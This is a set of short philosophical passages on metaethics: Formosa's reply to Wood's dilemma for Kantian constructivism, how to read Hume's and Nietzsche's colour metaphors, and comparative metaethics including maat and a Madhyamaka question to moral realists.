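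Wood asks Kantian constructivists whether a principle is valid because it passes Kant's test or passes the test because it is valid. The test seems arbitrary if passing it makes a principle valid, and unnecessary if the principle was valid already. Formosa's reply depends on the kind of value in question. On Formosa's reading, choice confers value on permissible ends but not on persons. If a woman decides to climb a mountain, and climbing it is permissible, her choice gives other people some reason to help her. If she had chosen to sail around the world, they would have had a reason to help with that instead. But her choices do not give her the worth she has as a person. A reader could not learn this distinction from the label "realist" or "constructivist", though Formosa arrived at it by considering the question that divides realists from constructivists.

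Hume's remark about gilding and staining does not settle whether moral judgments are beliefs, and neither do Nietzsche's similar remarks. An interpreter who knows this can stop treating them as evidence and look for passages that would distinguish the readings, such as the comparison of "duty" with "sin". Without the three competing theories, an interpreter could easily think that the metaphor of colour had already explained Nietzsche's view.

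We can extend the same approach to thinkers whom metaethicists have mostly ignored. *Comparative Metaethics* (Marshall 2020) collects essays on thinkers and traditions outside mainstream European philosophy, including the ancient Egyptian idea of *maat*, an order of truth and justice. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey left out non-Western questions, so its results can't show how philosophers would answer a question that Mādhyamikas put to moral realists: if "Killing is wrong" is as true as "The trolley is moving", what more does a realist want?
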